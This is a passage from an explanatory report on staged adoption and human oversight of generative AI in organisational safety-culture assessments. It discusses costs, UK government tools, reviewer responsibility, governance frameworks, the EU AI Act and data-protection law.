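With sampled checking, the 60 claims that nobody traces go into the report by default, so half the report has only human-on-the-loop oversight. The analyst still reads the transcripts to look for omissions. She saves four hours of tracing on a report that takes her 24 hours, so the firm might sensibly keep full checking. Sampling is more attractive for a consultation with tens of thousands of responses.

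### What the stages cost

In the invented example, each comparison takes 15 hours on top of normal work: four to run the model and tidy the draft, eight to trace its claims and three to compare it with the analyst's report. Five past cases and three parallel runs take 120 hours. The second analyst's attempt at an old case adds 40, for a total of 160.

Using the model with full checking saves 16 hours per report compared with manual analysis, so the firm recovers its investment after ten reports, or six months. A firm doing two assessments a year would need five years, by which time it would probably have changed models several times. Smaller organisations could pool their past cases, or use the model only as a second reader, which exposes them to fewer of its errors.

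### Three companies' worth of risk, and 21 companies' practice

The companies Webster and Westerman studied were moving up what the researchers call a risk slope. At the lowest level, individuals use a model for common tasks such as writing and summarising meetings. At the middle level, companies build tools for particular jobs and usually have employees review the outputs. The highest level covers products and customer-facing services, some of which run with no employee in the loop. Companies start with low-risk uses to get some value early and develop the skills that riskier uses require.

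Three of the article's examples illustrate this. An international energy company built a tool that can suggest mitigations or help rewrite an audit report, which is close to assessment work and belongs at the middle level. McKinsey reported that about 75% of its employees were actively using its internal research tool within a year, with time savings of up to 30%. CarMax, a used-car retailer, reported that its editors approved 80% of the text a model wrote for its car pages.

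These are the companies' own figures, and only CarMax's concerns the quality of the output. Webster and Westerman chose companies that had adopted generative AI early and broadly, and had no comparison group that skipped the lower levels. Their study describes how companies stage their use, but it can't show that staging reduced errors. Companies also don't have to complete one level before starting the next, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East notes that they can develop all three at once. Webster's advice in Stackpole's *How organizations can achieve big value with smaller AI efforts* to build up competencies before "the larger swings" is sensible, but it is not a measured result.

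### Assist and Consult in the UK government

Assist helps UK government communicators draft and review material. The government has published unusually detailed records of how it introduced Assist, although the tool does not assess organisations. According to Government Communications' *Supporting communicators with generative AI*, the team built a prototype in six weeks and began testing it with users in late 2023.

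In March 2024, assessors examined the tool against the 14 points of the government's Service Standard. The *GCS Co-Pilot alpha assessment report* (2024) lists eight green ratings and six amber. The assessors saw no evidence of plans for quality assurance as use grew, or for a standard way for users to review each other's outputs. They allowed a private beta, a trial with a limited group of users, on condition that the team dealt with the amber points within three months and obtained spending approval. *Government Communications Service Assist (formerly called GCS Co-Pilot)* (2025) records that by April 2025 the tool had green ratings on all 14 points and could go live.

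The assessors could have held the tool back, but they examined matters such as security, accessibility and user research, and neither report gives an error rate for Assist's outputs. An assessment firm could pass all these checks with a model that omits a third of the important findings.

The published results mostly concern use. Government Communications' *The People Factor* (2025) reports that more than half of government communicators had tried Assist by May 2025 and that about 30% of users logged in weekly. The Cabinet Office's *Assist*, the tool's official transparency record, reports that each user saves around three hours a week, based on user research. The Civil Service's *Government Communications scoop National AI Award* (2025) gives a similar figure of 3.5 weeks a year. Government Communications acknowledges that people often overestimate the time they save, so its evaluation plan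 includes timed tasks with a control group.

The assessors also asked how the team would avoid testing mainly on volunteers who were keen on AI. This was a fair concern, since many of the people who signed up were already experienced and confident with such tools. If an assessment firm runs the early stages with its keenest analysts, the tool could pass the checks for moving to the next stage when it would have failed them with other analysts.

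Consult's introduction came closer to measuring output quality. Computer Weekly reports that on its first live consultation, about cosmetic procedures in Scotland, experts reviewed all of the more than 2,000 responses by hand. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) found that the tool and the expert reviewers ranked the themes almost identically. However, the median review took 23 seconds, according to Incubator for AI, so the experts may not have examined each response closely.

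The government then said it needed to evaluate Consult's accuracy and efficiency further before using it across departments. This resembles a pass/fail test for wider use, but PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025) gives no score that Consult would have to reach. It also quotes a minister who expected to use the tool in his own department "very soon". A department that has already announced the next stage will find it harder to act on a disappointing evaluation.

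### From in the loop to on the loop

Almost all the practitioners Bosch and colleagues interviewed in March and April 2026 described human-in-the-loop as the current default. Many expected to move to human-on-the-loop. A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry thought organisations should always start with people in the loop and could gradually take them out of it as confidence grew.

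Some organisations can't reduce human supervision, whatever their test results. A retail bank in the study requires a human in the loop for all its AI systems, and a defence firm works under a national law that makes people responsible for lethal decisions. The interviews record what practitioners expect, and the study did not measure whether less supervision led to more errors.

Bosch and colleagues also give a reason not to expect every organisation to move through all the stages. Two of them had previously published a maturity model with five progressive levels, but the interviews led them to abandon that format. They now propose that an organisation should match the authority it gives AI to its means of checking and containing it, because too much authority creates risk and too little creates needless friction. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test. Under this hypothesis,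 the firm in the example could keep full checking permanently, and doing so would not mean it had fallen behind.

### Low-risk tasks with serious consequences

Organisations often start with tasks they consider low-risk, as on Webster and Westerman's slope. Relins and Birks's objection that an output's stakes change with its use also applies here. In another of their examples, a model that sorts incoming crime reports by priority could systematically give lower priority to a type of crime that mostly affects one group of people, even though the sorting seems routine.

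An assessment firm could make the same mistake. It might first use the model to choose which staff comments interviewers follow up, because this seems like clerical work. If the model ranks contractors' comments low, no interviewer asks about them, and the problem never appears in the transcripts. The analyst could then check all 120 claims and read every interview without finding it.

The objection is strong against any plan that relaxes checking because a task sounds harmless. It is weaker against the first two stages in the table, because drafts from past cases and parallel runs go only to the people comparing them. Once full checking begins, an analyst might forward an unreviewed summary to the maintenance manager, so the firm needs to label drafts and restrict who can open them.

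It also needs to know what people use the tool for. The Assist team analysed a random, anonymous sample of users' messages, then built software to monitor common uses and misuse. Similar monitoring could show that analysts had started using the model to rank staff comments, but not who later relied on the ranking.

### Whether the organisation can go back

A condition for going back is useful only if the organisation can act on it. Relins and Birks warn that sunk costs, staff dependence and public promises about productivity make a tool hard to withdraw once people use it in daily work. BABL AI's *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains* reports that 82% of users said they would not want to return to working without it. They may simply have found it useful, but managers would still face resistance if they took it away.

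Workload could be a bigger obstacle to returning to manual analysis. At 24 hours per report, the firm's 20 assessments take 480 hours a year. If the firm reassigns the analysts it no longer needs, those 480 hours will cover only 12 manual assessments at 40 hours each. The other eight clients will have to wait, and the firm will be tempted to explain away the evidence that it should go back.

The firm can keep this option open by not committing the saved hours until it has worked through several reports with full checking. It could also do two of its 20 assessments by hand each year. This would add 32 hours of work, but it would preserve the analysts' skills and supply new past cases for testing. Going back one stage is also much easier than giving up the tool. Returning from sampled to full checking adds only four hours per report.

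### When the model or the task changes

Relins and Birks argue that approval of one version of a model "says nothing about its successors", because a change in training can alter how the model behaves. This is an overstatement, since a new version will often do well on the same tasks. But average performance can improve while a particular kind of error becomes more common, and the firm's results from the earlier version would not reveal this.

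Assist shows how easily a tool's underlying model can change after the tool passes a gate. During the alpha phase, the team compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. By October 2025, six months after the final assessment, the team had updated the official record to show that Assist ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The Cabinet Office says it regularly reviews the abilities of new models, but a general review does not replace retesting on the tool's own tasks.

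A change of task can also invalidate earlier results. The underwater-vehicle consultant told Bosch and colleagues about engineers who extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a test environment, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. The consultant blamed the skipped tests, not the autonomy. For an assessment firm, the equivalent would be using a model that had passed its tests on safety culture to review a programme's finances without testing it again.

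Past cases are a convenient test for each new version, but repeating all five would take 75 hours, so two updates a year would use 150 of the 320 hours the firm saves. The firm could save time by keeping the same version for as long as the supplier offers it, retesting on two cases when it changes, and fully checking the next few reports. Testing on two cases would reveal a serious decline but could easily miss a small one.

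### The case for a pause

Relins and Birks would stop earlier than any of these stages allow. They recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers have methods to evaluate it on particular police tasks and enough findings to show how it behaves in those tasks. An independent body would decide when the evidence is sufficient, and could impose conditions or suspend approval later. They don't reject the technology, but they argue that if organisations gather evidence after deployment, the pressure to keep using it will crowd out the research.

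They also doubt that individual organisations can do this work well, because few have the expertise and all have reasons to want a favourable answer. The firm in the example has both problems. It sets its own thresholds and profits if it meets them.

A pause and a staged introduction are partly compatible. An organisation could carry out tests on past cases and parallel runs during a pause, because nobody relies on the model at either stage. Both would also supply some of the evidence needed to end the pause. The two approaches first conflict at the full-checking stage, when the model's text enters a real report.

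At that point, much depends on whether anyone can tell a good output from a bad one. An analyst can already trace a claim to a transcript without a new evaluation method. A culture rating has no agreed correct answer to test against, so the argument for a pause is much stronger there. A wrong rating at a hazardous site could also contribute to an injury, so assessors can't dismiss the argument merely because it comes from policing.

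### The case for moving faster

Delaying the tool's introduction also delays any time savings. Markson (2026) reports in *Copilot trial* that 3,549 staff using Microsoft 365 Copilot saved an average of 19 minutes a day during a six-month trial at the Department for Work and Pensions. The trial covered routine office tasks, where checking may take little time. In an earlier Australian government trial, verifying and editing outputs took up some of the time staff saved, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*. Up to 7% of participants said Copilot added time to their work.

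Introducing the tool in stages delays the benefit only slightly for the firm in the example. The firm loses 48 hours of savings during the three parallel runs, compared with 640 hours if it paused for two years. Going straight to full checking would save those 48 hours and the 160 hours of testing, but the firm would have no independent comparison to show what its reviewers were missing.

Slow adoption may also encourage people to use tools without permission. A digital-platform lead in one national government told Bosch and colleagues that about 94% of development staff used generative AI daily while internal policies were still being developed. At the retail bank, users copied AI-generated content into their work with no record of where it came from. An analyst who pastes a confidential interview into a public chatbot bypasses the staged introduction entirely and may break a promise of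 confidentiality to the interviewee.

This evidence shows that unsanctioned use is common in some workplaces, but not that caution causes it. One programme manager at a large technology company told Webster and Westerman's team that he used ChatGPT for non-confidential work even though his employer provided its own tools. So approving a tool quickly may not stop people from using others. During the early stages, the firm could give analysts a secure tool for tasks outside the assessment and require them to record any use of AI on assessment material. It would then know which supposedly manual reports were suitable to compare with the model's.

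## Who is responsible for oversight

Introducing a model in stages creates work that existing job descriptions don't cover, such as retesting the tool after each update and signing reports that a model partly wrote. Suppose the firm assessing the 400-person site says the analyst is responsible for oversight. This could mean that she does the checking, by reading the transcripts and tracing the claims. It could mean that she has authority over the output, so the report can't go out with a claim she has rejected. Or it could mean that she is accountable for the result and has to explain it to the client and the site's staff if the rating proves wrong.

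An organisation can easily divide these responsibilities among people who barely talk to each other. For example, a junior analyst might trace the 120 claims, a project director decide when the report goes out, and a partner who has read only the summary sign it. If the analyst finds that the transcripts don't support the claim about supervisors, but the director is behind schedule, the claim may reach the client even though all three did their jobs as described. This arrangement can work if the director has to respond to each problem the analyst finds and the partner sees the response before signing.

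Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, considers review and intervention inseparable, because a person who sees something going wrong has to be able to react. He distinguishes several levels of intervention: rejecting an output, modifying it, changing the rules for the current case, and changing them for future cases. The analyst needs to be able to reject and modify claims, while the tool's owner should be responsible for changing the instructions for all future reports.

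Herrmann also thinks that intervention should be the exception and that an organisation should replace or reconfigure a system that needs constant correction. If analysts strike out the same stock phrase about management from every draft, the tool's owner should rewrite its instructions, because a tired analyst will eventually miss the phrase.

### When it is fair to hold a reviewer responsible

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk.

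- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The analyst lacks this power if colleagues have already scored the site from the unreviewed draft. Sterz and colleagues also exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what she could do about it. For most checks, she needs the transcripts as well as the draft.
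- **Self-control:** she can choose a course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep can prevent this, as can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. An analyst whose bonus depends on the number of reports she finishes may have other priorities.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, but she also needs fitting intentions to be effective. An analyst who has the transcripts, the time and the authority but doesn't bother to check is therefore responsible for the errors she lets through. A colleague who cares a great deal but has ten minutes to check 120 claims has five seconds for each, so it would be unfair to blame that colleague for missing a misread passage in interview 9.

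She might still be responsible for approving the report. If she could have refused, or told the client that nobody had checked it properly, she had causal power over that choice. How much blame she deserves depends on whether refusing was a real option or would have meant losing her job.

Each of these conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much of each is enough in a particular setting. They also caution against treating their account as a legal test. A signature can make someone liable under a contract or a professional code even if she had little chance of finding the error.

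Giving someone the title of reviewer does not ensure that she feels responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a system in a scenario involving a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. An analyst who expects the director to overrule her may feel similarly about a wrong rating.

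Training can improve epistemic access, but organisations often assume that people already have the ability to oversee AI. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) argue that current regulations also assume this ability and provide no way to develop it. They propose teaching it at every level of education, but their paper is theoretical and does not test whether such teaching works. Job design also matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links self-control to stimulating work and autonomy, and suggests that satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely.

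Sterz and colleagues suggest that making people explain their decisions may make them more attentive, but that they may also stop overriding the system if every override means filing a report. The assessment firm can reduce this problem by requiring a record of acceptances too. If the analyst has to note which passage supports a claim before she approves it, approving is no longer much easier than objecting.

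### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, much of the blame fell on the operators, although the design of the systems had limited what they could understand and do.

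A review log can create a moral crumple zone in an assessment firm, where a person takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. Suppose the 400-person site has a serious accident a year after receiving a good rating, and an investigator finds the analyst's approval beside the claim that staff always report near misses. The analyst looks careless because the review log doesn't record that the firm doubled her workload that spring, or that nobody gave her the site's near-miss log. To judge her fairly, the investigator would need to know how many hours she had, what material she could see and what happened the last time she objected.

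The opposite problem is a responsibility gap, in which nobody can appropriately answer for what a system did. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) say this happens with generative AI because developers can't see how a model reaches its conclusions, users can't fully control it, and organisations struggle to trace decisions afterwards. They argue that at least one person must have decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome. Their method for writing such roles into software requirements got fairly good ratings in a user study, but most participants were students and nobody has tried the method on an industrial project.

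A firm may try to close a responsibility gap by naming someone as responsible for the report. If that person gets no extra time or authority, the firm has replaced the gap with a moral crumple zone, where the person takes the blame for errors they had little power to prevent.

More than one person can be responsible for the same failure. Sterz and colleagues allow for this when both the overseer and the organisation using the system meet their conditions for responsibility. For example, if a manager with the power to set an analyst's hours doubles her workload, and could have found out how long the checks take, the manager shares responsibility for a failure even if the analyst gave her approval.

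### Roles at the 400-person site

The table divides the work so that each person has the authority and time to perform their duties. The hours are invented, like the earlier ones, and exclude time spent on the interviews and on the analyst's decision about the rating.

| Role | Duty | Power | Time needed | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool owner | Maintain the instructions, retest the model when it changes, warn analysts of known faults | Change the instructions or suspend the tool | 30 hours per model change | Model version, instructions, test results |
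| Analyst | Read every transcript before opening the draft, decide the findings, propose a rating | Change or remove any claim | 16 hours per report | Notes made before seeing the draft, reasons for the rating |
| Reviewer | Trace all 120 claims and question weak inferences | Hold back a claim until someone resolves the problem | 8 hours per report | Passage read and decision made for each claim |
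| Attestor | Sign the report and answer for it | Refuse to sign, or change the rating | 3 hours per report | What she checked, any remaining disagreement |
| Commissioning client | Set the scope, supply documents, decide what to do about the findings | Correct facts, but not negotiate the rating | 2 hours to check facts | Corrections requested, action taken |
| Independent checker | Test whether the review works, decide challenges from staff | See confidential material, require a correction, report to the firm's board | 3 hours per report, plus any challenges | Errors the review missed, decisions on challenges |
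| People assessed | No duty to check the report | Correct their own statements, challenge a finding, receive a reply | 1 hour of paid time | Challenge and reply, stored without names where possible |

The analyst and reviewer together need 24 hours, the same as when the analyst did everything. The reviewer takes over the tracing, which doesn't require knowledge of the site, while the analyst still checks for omissions, where her memory of the interviews helps.

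The attestor can't repeat all this in three hours, but she can do more than read the summary. She could spend an hour on the report, an hour tracing the 15 claims that most affect the rating, and an hour going through disagreements with the analyst and reviewer. If she has only ten minutes, she can answer for the firm's decision to trust its process, but not for the findings.

The independent checker spends 80 minutes tracing 20 random claims, an hour reading one whole transcript, and the rest of the time comparing that transcript with the report. The tool owner spends 60 hours a year on two model changes, or three hours for each of the firm's 20 reports. The firm would need an attestor and a way to handle challenges even without a model. The tool owner and independent checker are additional, and their time reduces the saving from 16 hours per report to about ten.

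### When the analyst and reviewer can be the same person

One person can more easily be both analyst and reviewer when a model writes the draft than when people wrote every draft themselves. She can judge whether an interview supports a claim without defending her own prose. But once she has rewritten 20 claims and chosen a rating, the report contains a lot of her own work, and she is unlikely to notice an assumption she has held since the first interview.

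A conflict can also arise when the person overseeing a tool depends on it for her own work. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who has to find the best candidates for a job and also guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them. These duties conflict if correcting the unfairness means inviting candidates who look weaker. An analyst has a similar conflict if she finds a serious gap the day before her report is due.

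A second reviewer helps most if she works independently. If two reviewers each caught 44% of the errors, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch about 69%. The gain would probably be smaller, because errors that are hard for one person to notice are often hard for another. It could disappear if each reviewer is less careful because she knows the other is checking.

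One person can reasonably be both analyst and reviewer for an internal report that managers will use to plan a workshop, as long as somebody else signs it. A rating that a regulator will use needs a separate reviewer. So does any report whose analyst wrote the model's instructions, because she may not notice what those instructions left out. If she didn't think to ask about contractors, for example, the draft may contain little about them and she may not see the gap.

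In a consultancy with two partners, each can review the other's reports. A sole practitioner could pay an outsider for eight hours of tracing, if the interviewees have agreed that another person may read what they said.

### How staff can contest a finding

Staff at the site may know a claim is wrong, but they can't check it against the transcripts, which are confidential. The interview numbers that help the reviewer could also reveal who the interviewees are. If colleagues know the safety representative was the seventh person interviewed, "interview 7" identifies her. The firm can keep the numbered version for its own use and give the client one that states only how many people supported each claim.

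Before finalising the report, the firm could show staff the draft findings and give them two weeks to respond. If staff dispute the number of near misses, the firm can check it against the site's log. If night-shift fitters object to the finding "Supervisors stop unsafe work", the independent checker can read the cited passages to see whether any concern the night shift. The firm may then need to interview two more people or limit the claim to the day shift.

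A challenge to the rating is harder to settle. Staff shouldn't be able to negotiate it, because then managers could too, but staff should be able to ask which findings led to it. If one of those findings changes, the attestor should reconsider the rating and record why she changed or kept it.

The independent checker should decide challenges, because the analyst would be judging her own work if she decided them. Staff also need a way to object without giving their names to their employer, perhaps through a union or safety representative. The maintenance manager should see any finding about maintenance planning, and have a chance to respond, before his employer sees it.

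The firm shouldn't treat a lack of challenges as evidence that the report is right, since staff may be afraid to speak up, as they may be in interviews.

### What governance frameworks assign

Several bodies publish frameworks for deciding who does what. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) is the most detailed on generative AI. COSO is a joint initiative of five American and international bodies for accountants, finance executives and auditors, and many companies use its general framework for internal control.

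COSO recommends that every generative AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to make changes and is accountable for the outcome. It also recommends a chart showing who is responsible for things such as prompts and source datasets. The person who can configure the tool should not approve its output. For forecasts and other judgements, qualified people should review all material outputs, and the organisation should record any disagreement between them. People given these duties also need training, because assigning ownership to someone without the necessary skills makes failure more likely.

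The record should include the sources, the model version and known limitations. COSO wants enough documentation to establish what people evaluated, who approved it and when it changed, but not so much that it recreates the work the tool was meant to remove. For summaries, COSO suggests measuring how many need correction during review. An assessment firm could adopt nearly all of these practices unchanged.

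In its discussion of financial reporting, COSO says an organisation "relies" on AI if it depends on the output as part of the evidence that a control works. The organisation does not rely on AI if someone repeats the task for all or a sample of the items and documents the review, in which case the evidence requirements may be lighter. By analogy, an analyst who traced 60 of the 120 claims would not be relying on the model, even though nobody had checked the other 60. Applying the distinction to each claim separately is therefore safer in an assessment.

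The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework covers AI in general and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations are supposed to document roles and lines of communication, and to define who oversees AI systems and how. Executives are responsible for decisions about AI risk, so a firm that followed the framework could not leave those decisions entirely to its analysts.

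ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority, people to have a way to report concerns, and impartial auditors to examine the management system at intervals. Unlike the NIST framework, it is designed for certification by an outside body. A certificate applies to how the firm manages AI, so it is not evidence that the firm's report on a client's site is accurate.

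The Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, revised in 2020, applies to risk of any kind. People in the first line deliver the service and manage its risks, those in the second provide expertise and challenge, and internal auditors form the third, which is independent of management. At the assessment firm, the analyst and reviewer belong to the first line because they produce the report together. A risk specialist who decides whether the tool has passed a gate would be in the second line. The independent checker could be in the third line only if she answers to the board rather than the director whose reports she checks.

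These frameworks mostly assign duties to particular people or departments. Herrmann and Pfeiffer's idea of "organization in the loop" also considers how those people work together. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes specialists who jointly interpret a system's output, adapt their workflows and refine the rules. At the assessment firm, analysts might meet each month to compare the claims they struck out. If five of them had removed the same kind of over-broad claim, they would have a reason to change the tool as well as correct the individual reports.

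Herrmann also warns that managers' rules work only as far as people adopt them in everyday practice. A firm can require analysts to read the transcripts before the draft, but if they routinely open the draft first to save time, that habit determines how oversight works. A role table is therefore only a starting point, and the independent checker should find out what people actually do.

| Framework | Who it makes responsible | What the assessment firm still has to decide |
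|---|---|---|
| COSO | Named tool owners and qualified reviewers | How many errors a reviewer must catch |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Executives, for decisions about AI risk | Who reviews each report |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Top management, for assigning roles and authority | How to test whether a finding is right |
| Three Lines Model | Delivery staff, risk specialists and independent auditors | How the roles apply to AI |
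| Organization in the loop | Groups that interpret outputs and revise rules together | Who signs the report |

The frameworks agree that the people responsible should have authority, and that someone outside the daily work should check that work. This agreement is weak evidence that the arrangements work. The frameworks draw on long experience with other risks, but none reports how many errors in AI-written text a firm would catch by following it.

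### When an assessment becomes an evaluation of workers

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. Employment is one of the areas of use listed in Annex III that can put a system in this class. The employment entry covers systems intended to make decisions about working conditions, promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on personal traits or behaviour, or monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

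An assessment of whether the 400-person site reports near misses isn't obviously any of these. The model summarises what 12 people said about the site, and nobody's pay depends on the result. But if the client asks which supervisors fail to stop unsafe work, and the firm has the model rank them by name from the transcripts, the system is evaluating workers' behaviour, whatever the report is called.

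Many cases will fall between these two. The Act has an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Sorting comments by theme might qualify. The exception never applies to a system that profiles individuals, so a firm that builds up a picture of each supervisor from several interviews can't use it. It is less clear whether the exception covers a finding about the site's only maintenance manager, and a firm would be wise to take legal advice before it has a model draft one.

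Developers of general-purpose tools may not have designed them to evaluate people. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft European Commission guidance under which these developers would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their technical documents, marketing and contracts, or the high-risk duties would apply to them. If a tool's terms exclude employee evaluation and an assessment firm uses it for that anyway, the firm may take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or puts it on the market.

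#### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate, they must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. An assessment firm that names a reviewer but gives her no power to hold back a claim would not meet the authority requirement.

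Sterz and colleagues compared a near-final text of the Act with their four conditions. The power to override and stop a system corresponds to causal power and self-control, and the requirements on understanding correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent because the law mainly regulates conduct. They also point out that Article 14's list includes understanding the system's output but not its input. This omission is significant for an assessment because a reviewer can interpret a summary correctly without knowing that the night shift was never interviewed.

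These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply to Annex III systems, including those for employment, from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026.

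Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A tool that detects fear or sarcasm in an interview recording could therefore be illegal, even if it helps an assessor interpret a remark. The safety exception doesn't necessarily cover such a tool just because the interview is about safety.

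### Meaningful human involvement in data protection and employment law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to assessments that involve personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, but under some of these the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

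Article 22 is unlikely to apply to a rating for a whole site, because such a rating is not normally a decision about an individual. It could apply if the employer uses a model's ranking of supervisors to decide who loses a bonus, even if a manager approves the list without reading it. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. These requirements are close to causal power and epistemic access.

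The firm that produces a score can also have duties under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if another organisation acts on the score. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a consultancy whose model scored individual supervisors could not claim that the client's managers provided human oversight if those managers nearly always followed the scores.

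The UK changed its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The new rules permit significant automated decisions more widely, but restrict those that use sensitive data such as health records. People must still be able to learn about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

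Under California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions, an employer could consider a model-written claim about a named supervisor when deciding whether to dismiss him, but could not leave that decision to the model.

People identified in an assessment have other rights too. Under the GDPR, the maintenance manager can ask the firm for a copy of the personal data it holds about him, which can include other people's opinions of his work, and can ask it to correct inaccuracies. The firm has to weigh his request for a copy against the rights of the people who gave those opinions. It therefore shouldn't promise interviewees complete secrecy, and it has another reason to make sure someone checks any claims a model writes about individuals.

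### Green's criticism of oversight rules

In his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight those policies require. His argument challenges the assumption behind both legal duties and role tables that a capable person with enough authority can make an AI tool safer.

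In his view, the policies can then do harm by legitimising flawed tools. A government agency might hesitate to use an unreliable algorithm by itself, but go ahead once it has added a human reviewer. If the reviewer can't detect the errors, the public gets the unreliable algorithm and a false assurance. Responsibility also moves from the officials who chose the tool to the reviewer, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

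Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and produce evidence that people can carry out the proposed oversight. The public or its representatives could then review the proposal and reject it.

Such evidence is scarce in the related field of recruitment. Tripathi, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the use of large language models in hiring decisions*, found that human oversight and bias auditing made up about 40–45% of the safeguards that studies mentioned. Across all safeguards, roughly 60–65% of mentions described untested proposals. Fewer than a quarter of studies proposed a concrete mechanism for addressing accountability risks. The review coded only titles, abstracts and keywords, so it may have missed some tests, but the pattern supports Green's complaint that people recommend human oversight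 before they know whether it works.

Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but think it would be a mistake to dismiss human oversight altogether. They describe the evidence as mixed because some studies found that people did identify a system's errors. They argue that critics and supporters first need to agree on what makes oversight effective. A study in which reviewers had no time and no access to the facts shows that oversight fails under those conditions, but reviewers who have both might do better.

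This is a reasonable reply, though it can become an excuse. If an organisation blames every failure on unmet conditions, no evidence could count against human oversight. To avoid this, it has to specify the conditions beforehand and, if its reviewers meet them and still miss most of the errors, accept the result as evidence against oversight.

Green's criticism, like the argument for a pause, applies less strongly to tracing a claim to its source than to reviewing a culture rating. Many of the tools he had in mind are more like the rating. For example, an official who sees a defendant's risk score may have no way to check it, because the predicted outcome has not happened yet.

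Taking people out of the process would not answer his criticism either, because the flawed tool would remain. His proposal is closer to the planted-error tests and gates the firm could use before relying on drafts, with the important difference that he wants an outside body to judge the results. The firm could partly meet this aim by giving clients its reviewers' detection rate. Clients cannot tell from "our analysts review every AI-assisted report" how much protection the review provides. If they are told that reviewers caught seven of the last ten planted errors, with omissions counted separately, they can decide whether that is good enough for a hazardous site.
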